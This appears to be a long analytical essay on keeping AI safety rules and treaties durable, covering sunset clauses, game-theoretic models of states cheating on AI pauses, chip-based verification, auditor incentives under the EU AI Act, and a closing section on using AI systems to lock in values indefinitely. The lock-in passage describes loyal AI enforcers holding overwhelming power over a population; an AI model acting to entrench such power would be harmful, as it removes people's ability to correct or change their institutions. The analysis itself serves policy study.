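Different parts of an AI rule need different amendment procedures. Engineers may have to revise a safety test every few months, but a ban on releasing systems that fail the test should not change that often. A legislature could keep control of the ban and let a technical agency revise the test. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a similar division, since its members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty.

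Under this arrangement, an agency can undo the ban without amending it, by making the test easy to pass. The law should therefore set a minimum standard for the test and protect that standard as strongly as the ban. Partlett says in *Expanding Revision Clauses in Democratic Constitutions* that a revision process needs broad representation and real deliberation, and must avoid capture by a factional majority. A body of technical experts on AI could easily be captured in this way, because so many AI experts work for the companies the rule covers.

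A simple majority might be enough to tighten a limit, while loosening it could require two-thirds. This makes sense if an overly lax limit could cause irreversible harm. But it also makes an overly strict limit hard to correct, and a state that foresees this may refuse to join or may insist on an easy exit. If members can leave, the notice period should be longer than the time a departing member would need to gain a dangerous lead. A year may be too short for a state that already has the computers and staff.

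Frequent reviews suit a technology that changes quickly, but each one takes effort and gives opponents another chance to weaken the rules. It seems sensible to review technical details every year or two and the central prohibition much less often, with an early review allowed after a serious accident.

### What happens when renewal fails

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It did not renew the ban, which lapsed in 2004 without opponents having to win a vote to repeal it.

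Suppose an AI safety law comes up for review every ten years. At each review, there is a 70% chance that its supporters can pass a renewal, a 5% chance that its opponents can pass a repeal, and a 25% chance that neither side can pass anything. The law has a 2.8% chance of surviving ten reviews if it expires unless renewed, and a 60% chance if it stays in force unless repealed. Political support is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens in a deadlock.

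A sunset clause can also protect people if it applies to a permission. Imagine a law that bans a risky type of AI training but allows licensed companies to do it until 2030. If the legislature is deadlocked in 2030, the training has to stop. A sunset on restrictions favours developers instead, so anyone who proposes a sunset clause for an AI law as a neutral compromise should say which kind they mean.

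If a rule continues by default, its supporters can ignore the review and leave outdated provisions in place. A legislature could instead choose a fallback that nobody likes, such as a stricter temporary limit that applies until the two sides agree on a new one. This would give companies a reason to negotiate. But they might also expect the legislature to postpone the stricter limit when the date arrives, and the EU's delays to its AI Act suggest that this expectation would be reasonable.

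The same choice arises for treaties. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, its legal limits expired with it. An AI treaty could avoid this by continuing from one term to the next unless its members agree on changes. But if the coffee quotas had worked that way, Brazil would have had little reason to give up any of its share, because the growing exporters' bargaining power came from the prospect of having no agreement.

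An AI treaty could keep its safety obligations in force by default but set an expiry date for the terms that divide costs and benefits, such as who pays for inspections or how much computing power each member may use. Members would then have to renegotiate those terms, but a deadlock would not lift the treaty's restrictions on dangerous systems.

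## The case for institutions that enforce themselves

A treaty that stays in force during a deadlock still needs its members to obey it. Supermajority rules and renewal clauses govern how a treaty is amended or lapses, so they won't stop a state from secretly training a prohibited AI system. There is no world police force to stop it either. National police can act against a company, but only if the government wants them to, and the government may depend on that company for its defence.

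Supporters of self-enforcing institutions argue that a rule lasts only while every party strong enough to break it prefers to obey it. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* holds the extreme version of this view, that only self-enforcing constitutions have any force. The powerful don't have to be selfish for this to work. A government may comply because it fears an accident or dislikes lying, as long as these reasons outweigh what it would gain by cheating.

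### When compliance pays

Suppose two states agree to limit AI development, and each decides every year whether to comply. While both comply, each gets a payoff of *R* a year. A state that cheats while the other complies gets a larger payoff, *T*. When the other state finds out, the agreement breaks down for good, and each gets *P*, which is smaller than *R*, every year after that. Each state gives next year's payoff a weight *d* relative to this year's, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

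Complying forever is worth *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *T* this year and *P* in every later year, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that compliance is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − *d*)*T* + *dP*, which rearranges to

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If cheating stays hidden for *n* years, the cheater collects *T* each year before the punishment starts, and *dⁿ* replaces *d* on the left side.

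| *T* | *R* | *P* | Years of cheating before punishment | Lowest *d* that sustains compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 21 | 3 | −15 | 1 | 0.5 |

A government that has a 10% chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a *d* of at most 0.9 even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. It would comply easily in the first case and only just in the second. In the third, cheating is no more profitable per year than in the first, but slow detection removes most of the government's margin.

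### What AI may do to each term

AI could make *T* very large, since a secret lead might bring military or economic dominance. It could also raise *R*, if members share the benefits of the AI systems they allow. *P* may be very low, because the alternative to an agreement could be a race that ends in catastrophe. As the last row of the table shows, a terrible alternative can offset a large temptation to cheat. But the threat of a breakdown deters a state from cheating only if that state believes it, and other states that dread a race may tolerate some cheating rather than start one.

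The effect on *d* depends on what people expect. Officials who think AI will transform the world within five years may care little about the tenth year of a treaty. Faster progress also makes slow inspections riskier, because a cheater can do more before anyone notices. AI tools might help inspectors catch cheating sooner.

The argument changes if one successful breach could let a state with a decisive lead prevent the others from ever punishing it. If the breach were certain to succeed and the state then received *T* every year, no value of *d* would be high enough to deter it, because cheating would yield more than compliance every year.

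Now suppose the others have a chance *c* of catching the breach in time. If they do, everyone gets *P* from then on, and if they don't, the cheater gets *T* forever. Compliance is at least as good when *R* ≥ *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, or

*c* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The fraction is the same as before, but it is now the lowest acceptable chance of catching a cheater, and the condition no longer depends on *d*. The others must be able to catch at least half of all breaches when *T* is 5 and at least nine in ten when *T* is 21. The hope of future favours won't restrain a state that expects a permanent lead, so inspectors have to catch a breach before it succeeds.

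### Knowing when to resist

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asks why a ruler who is stronger than any one citizen would respect anyone's rights. He answers that citizens can remove a ruler if enough of them act together, so the difficulty is getting them to act at the same time.

Suppose a ruler can take 3 units of wealth from each of two groups (the numbers are invented). Resisting costs a group 1 unit and works only if both groups resist. If both do, each loses 1. If neither does, each loses 3, and a group that resists alone loses 4. Each group should therefore resist if it expects the other to, and submit otherwise. Joint resistance and joint submission are both stable, and the ruler's behaviour depends on which one people expect.

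A constitution can help by stating the ruler's limits so clearly that both groups recognise the same breach. It then serves as a *focal point*, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Weingast stresses that this is harder when the groups' interests differ. A ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. The second group will then help the victim only if it expects to need the same help later.

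Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to societies with no central enforcer, where people punish offenders by refusing to deal with them. They conclude that this works only if the law has certain qualities, including clarity, stability and openness. Similarly, if an AI developer broke a safety rule, its chip suppliers, customers and cloud providers could do it great harm if they all refused to deal with it, but any one of them that acted alone would mostly lose money. They would struggle to coordinate around a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" models, because they would disagree about whether the developer had broken it. A numerical limit would make coordination easier, even if it measured danger less accurately.

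### Three conditions and the American case

Weingast and his co-authors later turned this into a theory of why some constitutions last. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) lists three conditions. The constitution must lower the stakes of politics, so that ordinary citizens and powerful groups can accept losing an election. It must provide focal points, so that people agree on what counts as a breach. And it must adapt to shocks, which Law & Liberty's summary, *The Stability of Constitutions*, says include new technology and population change.

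Their main case is the United States. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, let Congress ask the states for money but not punish those that didn't pay. Each state had a reason to let the others pay. Amendments needed unanimity, so Rhode Island alone could block a proposed 5% import duty, as Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) recount in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*.

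The constitution of 1787 did better. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast describes how some Federalist voters decided their own party had abused its powers and helped vote President John Adams out in 1800. His theory requires voters to act this way, punishing a breach even when it hurts their opponents. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery.

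Southern slaveholders would stay in the union only if they believed the national government would leave slavery alone. The constitution gave them several protections, but a large enough northern majority could have overcome these. Weingast's *American Civil War Project*, an unfinished book manuscript, argues that an informal rule provided the further protection they needed. By 1796 there were eight free and eight slave states, and Congress then preserved the balance by admitting new states in pairs. Since every state has two senators, this gave each side a veto in the Senate. When Missouri's admission as a slave state threatened the balance in 1820, Congress also admitted Maine as a free state and divided the remaining western territory between the two sides.

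The balance broke down in the 1850s. Immigration made the North grow faster, and the rising price of slaves made slavery unprofitable in the West, so the South ran out of places to form new slave states. California entered as a free state in 1850 without a new slave state to match it, and an attempt to admit Kansas as a slave state failed. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, but he opposed its expansion. On Weingast's account, slaveholders saw that they were losing their veto and getting only a promise in return, one that would not bind the next president. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded after Lincoln won the 1860 election.

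A state that is ahead in AI could be in Lincoln's position. It might sincerely promise its rivals never to use its lead against them, but they would still have to worry about its next government. A veto or an inspection right would reassure them more, provided it still worked after the balance of power changed.

### Venice and Genoa

Game theory explains well why an institution persists, but less well why it ends, because if everyone already prefers to obey, only an outside shock seems able to change their behaviour. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that an institution can also change itself, by slowly altering the conditions that make people want to obey it.

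They call such conditions *quasi-parameters*. Wealth, military strength and people's loyalties seem fixed in any given year, so people take them for granted when deciding how to act. Over decades, the institution changes them. A *self-reinforcing* institution changes them so that people want to obey in a wider range of situations, while a *self-undermining* institution narrows that range. Behaviour may not change for a long time, because people pay limited attention, lack information and find it hard to coordinate on anything new. The institution's collapse can therefore look sudden even though its causes were gradual.

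Genoa is their example of a self-undermining institution. From about 1096, its leading clans shared power through elected consuls, and each clan refrained from attacking the others because they were armed too. Peace made the city rich, which made control of it worth more. The clans bought land, fortified their parts of the city and taught their members to avenge insults. After 1154, the threat of attack by the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, kept them at peace. Civil wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, and civil war soon broke out in Genoa. The clans had stayed at peace without an external threat before 1154, but by now they had more to fight over.

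In 1194 the city tried a cleverer arrangement, hiring an outsider each year, the *podestà*, as its military leader, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers. If one clan attacked, he would side with the others, because the city paid him at the end of the year and a clan that had seized it would have no reason to pay him. The arrangement kept the peace for a while, but the clans went on arming and recruiting followers in case it failed, until no podestà could restrain them.

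Venice's violent clans also fought for centuries over the office of doge, the city's ruler. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, the Venetians limited the doge's power and adopted rules that shared offices and profits among all the important clans. To choose a doge, they drew thirty names by lot from the Great Council, then held nine more rounds of drawing lots and delegating. No committee could have two members of the same family. A clan could gain little by building a private army, and it expected all the others to unite against it if it tried to seize power. Over time, the clans' military strength mattered less, which made the rules easier to keep.

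The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two cities, and Greif and Laitin already knew how both had fared. They also suspect that Venice started with less inequality among its clans and had a series of able leaders. If so, some of Venice's success may come from those advantages rather than from its rules.

### Enforcement that decays

Under this theory, enforcement decays when the institution's own effects raise the fraction (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). As the fraction rises, compliance needs more patience or better detection, even though nobody has yet broken the rule. Enforcement can also weaken because a government cuts the inspectors' budget, but that is easy to see.

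Suppose *R* is 3, *P* is 1 and both states have a *d* of 0.9. *T* starts at 5 and rises by 1 a year, because the states keep buying computers that the agreement forbids them to use fully. If each state judges by current payoffs, both comply for seventeen years. In the eighteenth, the fraction passes 0.9 and each does better by cheating. An inspector counting violations would have found none before then.

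A safety rule can also weaken because it works. If it prevents accidents for a generation, people may forget why they feared a world without it. In the original example, if the perceived value of *P* rises from 1 to 2.5, the lowest *d* that sustains compliance rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Other effects strengthen the rule. Inspectors get better at their job, and companies invest in the kinds of AI that the rule allows, which raises *R*. This resembles *increasing returns*, in which each step makes the next one more attractive, but Greif and Laitin count as reinforcement any change that widens the conditions under which people obey, even if it makes the institution less beneficial.

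Their account depends on people not seeing the change coming. If a state knows the agreement will fail in year eighteen, it has a reason to cheat in year seventeen. That gives its rival a reason to cheat in year sixteen, and the same reasoning can extend to earlier years. Medieval clans may not have calculated like this, but intelligence agencies count their rivals' chips, so a decaying AI agreement may fail earlier than the theory suggests.

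### Objections to the theory

When the repeated-game condition holds, compliance is possible but not guaranteed. If each state expects the other to cheat, both do best by cheating, so mutual cheating is stable too. The condition can therefore be used to rule out agreements that can't work, but not to predict which of the rest will. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they don't yet know how to create legal order where none exists. This is a serious gap for AI, where most of the institutions have yet to be built.

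Another difficulty is that nobody can observe *T*, *R*, *P* or *d* directly. If an institution survives, a theorist can say that the powerful must have preferred to obey it, and if it fails, that they must have stopped. This leaves room for conflicting readings of the American Civil War. Weingast's manuscript treats the war as a breakdown of the constitution, which the theory has to explain. Mittal and colleagues say in a footnote that it was not a constitutional failure as such, but the result of incompatible visions of the union. The theory would be easier to trust if its supporters made more predictions. Greif and Laitin, for example, predict that the main political divisions in Nigeria will reinforce themselves while those in Estonia may not.

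An institution can also be stable and unjust. The American balance rule kept the peace by protecting slaveholders. So did the constitution's requirement that the government compensate owners for any property it took, including slaves. Mittal and Weingast say that self-enforcing democracy returned for white males after 1877. Venice shared power only among its noble clans.

A self-enforcing institution has to satisfy whoever can wreck it, and those people may not deserve what they ask for. Two leading AI powers could probably make a stable agreement to share the benefits of AI between themselves and keep other countries from developing their own AI, but stability alone is no reason to want such an agreement.

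### Formal models of AI agreements

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does, so a moratorium needs no punishments. If they fear it too little, both race. At levels of concern in between, a joint pause and a joint race may both be stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. In another case, the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

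The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. The model also uses the same estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, but a moratorium could fail simply because one government believed its scientists and the other didn't.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two states would keep an agreement that they enforce through devices built into AI chips. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Suppose winning a race is worth *U*, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the first to cheat wins with probability *w* if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is then stable when *U*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1. If *U* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, *w* must be below 0.74. They think inspectors could detect cheating fast enough to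 keep *w* below that level.

The limit on *w* is sensitive to the inputs. If winning is worth 2, it falls from 0.74 to 0.56. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than die, and that this could make cheating more tempting. If only the value of defeat changes, from 0 to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.61. They also say that cooperation is stable whatever the value of *w* if *p* exceeds 1/*U*, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. For a state that values winning at 4, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 75%, not 25%.

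The two researchers compare chips that only report their activity with chips that block forbidden programs. Reporting lets the other side respond quickly to cheating, but both sides keep large stocks of usable computers, so a breakdown could start a very fast race. Genoa's clans were in a similar position. Blocking would prevent ordinary cheating, but if one state bypassed the restriction, its rival's chips would still be locked, so the cheater's chance of winning might be higher than with reporting alone.

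*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) applies the repeated-game condition to developers of artificial general intelligence and assumes that an audit catches a cheater 80% of the time. However, its proof relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every breach. With the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, correcting for this raises the required *d* from 0.5 to only 0.56 if auditors visit every developer each year, but to 0.83 if they visit each developer one year in four on average. Young's sanctions also take effect automatically within 72 hours of a confirmed breach, which assumes that the members will not block them.

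*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed model. Two countries agree to pause frontier AI, but each can secretly resume. Like the economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties, the model requires terms that make members want to join as well as comply. Each country's payoff is 2.5 from a joint pause before the cost of monitoring, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from a race. With these payoffs, a chance of about 32% of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, since (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32. At that detection rate, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

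The time available to catch a cheater shrinks during the pause. A country that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep acquiring computers, so after two years of full compliance the follower could catch up in less than six months. As this time shrinks, inspectors have to check more often, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. The agreement can't start at all if the cost doubles, or if the cost stays the same but the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

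The enforcement of this agreement decays over time. Computing power would grow even without the agreement, but the pause holds AI below what the computers could achieve, which makes a breach quicker. Gan finds that the agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, because cooperation then becomes safer and more valuable.

The model also shows the limits of relying on a terrible alternative. In the scenario Gan bases the technology on, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to retaliate is not believable. It becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and monitoring becomes too expensive about four months later.

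Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country cannot stop cheating once it has started. It also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is a victory in itself. In the main scenario, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after the pause ended, so a rival that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating. Gan also considers one review of the agreement at a time, with no renegotiation between reviews. Members of a real agreement could change its terms as the time for detecting a breach got shorter, if they saw the problem early enough and could agree on who should pay for the extra inspections.

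## The case for building support that grows with time

The pause in Gan's model gets harder to keep every month, but other rules may gain support over time. People who live under a rule learn its procedures, take jobs that depend on it and buy equipment that fits it, so each year they have more to lose from its repeal. On this view, the founders of an AI institution should worry less about how hard the rule is to amend and more about how many people would be worse off without it.

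This is a case of increasing returns, which lead to *path dependence*, meaning that later outcomes depend on early events that could have gone differently.

### Early draws from an urn

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) explains the idea with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn holds 100 balls. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being red. After all 98 draws, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

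Nobody can predict red's final share, but in any one urn the share soon settles, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The first draw moves red's share by 17 percentage points and the hundredth by less than one. If the first ball is red, red ends up with a majority three times out of four.

Now suppose that someone who prefers red can slip extra red balls into an urn that is half red.

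| Balls already in the urn | Red's expected final share after one extra red ball | Extra red balls needed to raise that share to two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1 |
| 10 | 55% | 5 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 500 |

The reason to win support for an AI rule early is that a small effort still makes a difference then. But auditors retire and companies go bankrupt, so the rule's supporters have to keep recruiting. Its opponents can recruit too.

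### Why people stay on a path

The economist Brian Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns in technology, which fellow economist Douglass North applied to institutions. One source is *set-up costs*, because of which people who have already built an organisation would usually rather keep it than build a new one. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations, nearly all of which had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it in the late 1990s. The study covers only associations that became very large, so it doesn't show how a typical new one fares.

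*Learning* makes a familiar institution work better than an untried one. When the Great Depression came, Swedish officials knew how to run public works and could expand them to create jobs. British officials knew how to run unemployment insurance and found it easier to pay more benefits than to start a job-creation programme.

*Coordination* matters when a rule is more useful because others follow it. According to *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. The early trains and rails have all worn out, but the gauge is still in use.

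*Expectations* can also keep an institution going. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) argues that shared experience helps people form matching expectations, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. For example, voters who expect a new party to lose don't want to waste their votes on it, so the old parties survive.

Pierson adds a source with no close equivalent in technology. People who win political authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, which makes them harder to remove.

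### Social Security

Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* for the effects of existing policies on later politics. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) uses US Social Security as an example. Since 1939 the scheme has paid each generation's pensions out of the wages of the next. Workers who pay, say, 10% of their wages into the scheme would have to save perhaps another 10% for themselves if the government moved them to private accounts, because they would still be paying for their parents' pensions. Ending the scheme would have cost little in its early years, when few people had earned a pension. By the 1980s nearly every worker had a claim, and Pierson thinks this "double-payment problem" helps explain why President Reagan could not privatise the scheme.

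In Britain, by comparison, Labour and Conservative governments alternated so often in the 1960s and 1970s that the country never developed a mature earnings-related pension scheme, and Margaret Thatcher was able to shift much of the system towards private pensions. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a programme is most vulnerable before people have built their plans around it.

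Policies can also help interest groups to organise. AARP, the American lobby for older people, attracted members by selling health insurance that filled gaps in public provision. In countries that let trade unions run unemployment funds, union membership rose rapidly and stayed high. In both cases people had a private reason to join a group that then fought for a common cause.

Pensioners defend public pensions because they receive them, but an AI safety rule has no obvious equivalent group. If the rule prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, but nobody receives a cheque and few people will know they were in danger. Its most dependable defenders may therefore be the people who earn a living from it, such as inspectors and auditors.

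### Would people switch to something better?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that people stay on an inferior path for long if they know of a better one. If a technology will be worth more in the long run, investors can profit by covering its early losses, and patents let its inventor keep some of the gains. If nobody could have known at the time that another technology was better, Liebowitz and Margolis think it is misleading to call the choice inefficient. Critics also dispute some favourite examples of path dependence, including the claim that the QWERTY keyboard beat superior rivals.

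Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital to build one. Politicians gain little from reforms that pay off after the next election, and voters often can't tell which policy caused which result. This reply is good where a legislature imposes a single standard but weaker where the law lets auditors choose their methods, because a firm with a better safety test can then sell it.

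Pierson concedes that knowing about path dependence may not help policymakers much if they can't identify it in advance. Acting early is also useful only if they know which path is better, and in the early years of a technology, people know the least about which rules will work.

### Policies that make enemies

Some policies organise their opponents better than their supporters, which may make them self-undermining in Greif and Laitin's sense. In the early 1970s the US Congress passed regulations that covered many industries, whereas older rules had each targeted one. Pierson recounts that the new regulations made business executives more aware of their common interests. They founded or revived groups that represented firms across the economy, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

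The EU's AI Act also covers many industries and has drawn a similar response. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* says compliance would initially cost €600,000, including certification and staff, and would cut smaller companies' profits by 30–40%. These are the industry's own figures, and it had an incentive to choose high ones. The industry groups asked for a postponement.

People do not automatically defend a policy that benefits them. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, describes how scholars have grown reluctant to assume that stability sustains itself. Beneficiaries have a reason to protect an institution, but they may not do the work, or they may lose the power to do it. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020), in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, go further, arguing that most institutions are constantly changing, although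 early choices still influence the direction.

### Who defends AI rules in 2026?

The clearest evidence that auditors will defend AI rules comes from the dispute over the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended and delayed the AI Act. BSI, a British-based standards and certification group, is already a *notified body*, a firm authorised to check products under EU law. BSI (2026) told legislators that it was investing in AI expertise and that it opposed any open-ended delay. It also objected to a proposal to bar assessors from examining the training data of AI in certain products, and asked for a guaranteed role in assessing systems built on general-purpose AI.

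BSI got some of what it wanted. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission had proposed to start the main obligations only once technical standards were ready, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The draft also said that the EU's AI Office "may entrust" certain assessments to notified bodies, while the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that the Commission "shall entrust" them. Neither change proves that BSI had much influence, since others may have wanted them too.

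BSI lost on machinery, which legislators moved out of the group of products that assessors check directly against the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, called the change a major win for manufacturers and said it would save a typical small firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Part of that money would have been paid to assessors, so the two groups had opposing financial interests in the change.

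The assessors might have been stronger if governments had appointed them on time. In November 2025 the head of TIC Council, which represents testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the deadline to name the authorities that approve assessors. The final regulation amending the Act then listed the late arrival of standards and assessment arrangements among its reasons. When critics attacked the deadlines, hardly anyone yet made a living from work that depended on them. BSI warned that uncertainty about the dates could discourage further investment. If it does, each delay makes the next one easier.

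The AI auditing profession is even younger in the United States. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to commission yearly independent audits from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, endorsed the bill. But it takes no cash from leading AI companies (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026), so its support doesn't show that auditors will defend a rule because they profit from it. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, is a better example because it wants outsiders to inspect AI training runs and plans to do such work itself.

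Experience should make auditing cheaper. In August 2026 AVERI tested one of Google's models without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. According to the trial's technical report, the extra computing cost was below 5%, and legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. Lawyers and engineers who have done this work once can probably do it faster next time, and their new skill will be worth little if the audits stop.

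Other possible supporters have done less. Some standards bodies are working on AI, but Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes a dedicated, industry-funded US body for frontier models as only a proposal. The Decoder suggests that insurers could require companies to undergo audits, but they could instead refuse to cover AI risks. Chip-level monitoring strong enough to enforce a treaty is still mostly a design, so few people have a stake in running it yet.

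Compliance staff already exist, but they work for companies that may want weaker rules. AFME, which represents financial firms, says its industry is working hard to implement the AI Act, but it still supports considering a delay. Money already spent on compliance does not by itself make a company support a rule, though it may if the rule also holds back competitors that have not yet paid to comply.

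### Who benefits from having no limits?

The companies that build data centres have invested far more than the auditors have. Stanger reports that the biggest cloud companies were expected to spend about $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, while AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched. The comparison exaggerates the political imbalance, because the $700 billion is for construction rather than lobbying. But the owners and their lenders need the computers to earn money for years.

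Data centre owners will not necessarily oppose every safety rule. A test that delays a new model by a month still lets them run older models, whereas a cap on computing would leave expensive machines idle. A rule that lets owners earn money from permitted uses should provoke less opposition than a cap, although it also leaves more computing power available to anyone who cheats.

Users may resist restrictions on systems they rely on. Stanger points out that people can't take their accumulated history with one company's AI to a rival, and that universities increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power. These points show dependence, but not yet organised opposition to safety rules. But users also want protection. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* quotes the European consumer organisation BEUC, which criticised the Omnibus for removing safeguards.

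### How a bad standard survives

Increasing returns depend on how many people have invested in a rule, whether or not the rule works. California, New York and Illinois all apply their frontier AI laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though New York also has a cost test. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. This gives the framework a powerful supporter, but a company that has to obey several states has good reason to want them to agree on a threshold even if it is the wrong one.

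Suppose each state gains 1 unit for every other state that uses the same definition, and would gain 1.5 units from switching to a better one. If only one other state uses the old definition, a state that switches alone gains 1.5 and loses 1, so it switches. If two others use it, the state would lose 2, so it keeps the old definition, even though all three would gain by switching together. Each state that adopts the old definition makes it harder for the others to leave. If Congress passed a federal law, it could move them all at once.

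Auditors may defend a weak standard too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the Illinois audits check whether companies follow safety frameworks that the companies wrote themselves. An auditor can earn a good living by confirming that a company has kept undemanding promises. Companies in Illinois also choose their own auditors, so a strict auditor risks losing the contract.

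AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Similarly, under the new EU regulation, the developers of some high-risk systems pay the notified body, but the Commission assigns the work. If a technical agency also revises the tests regularly, auditors will have a stake in the survival of auditing but less reason to defend any particular test.

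## The case for giving enforcement to AI systems

Most approaches so far leave enforcement to people, who grow old, change their minds and sometimes take bribes. An AI system doesn't have to do any of these things, so some researchers think AI could enforce rules for far longer than any human institution has lasted.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the fullest version of this argument in 2022, in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought publishes. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. People could then preserve a detailed record of a set of values indefinitely and build an institution that faithfully carries them out. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.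 Its values could be almost anything, from a ban on certain weapons to reverence for a particular religion.

The three researchers claim only that this is feasible, not that it is desirable. The philosopher William MacAskill warned in a 2026 interview with Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent.

### Why governments have fallen

The argument starts from the ways in which governments have ended or changed course in the past.

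| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Nobody can ask the Bible's authors about new technologies | AI systems that store the founders' values and can answer questions |
| Succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | Enforcers that do not age |
| Betrayal by staff | Soldiers launch a coup, or let one happen | Loyal AI systems in every essential job |
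| Revolt | Rebels defeat a government that its own forces still support | Overwhelming power over the population |
| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | The absence of any comparable outside power |

Removing one cause of change may not help much. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the Forethought paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Something else would usually bring the regime down soon. The proposal therefore needs all of its parts to work.

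### Keeping the instructions intact

A written constitution preserves the founders' words but not their judgment. An AI system could spend months asking the founders how their rules apply to difficult cases, and later generations could then consult the system. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, people could even consult copies of the founders' minds.

Computer memory decays, but keeping several copies of the data makes it possible to correct the errors. In a reply to a reader named Trammell, Finnveden estimated how much copying would be needed to preserve data for a billion years. He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which a single bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving that long. If a computer kept five copies of each bit and reset them every day to the majority value, an error would become permanent only if at least three of the five flipped on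 the same day. A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would then have a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error. With three copies, it would end up with about two million errors.

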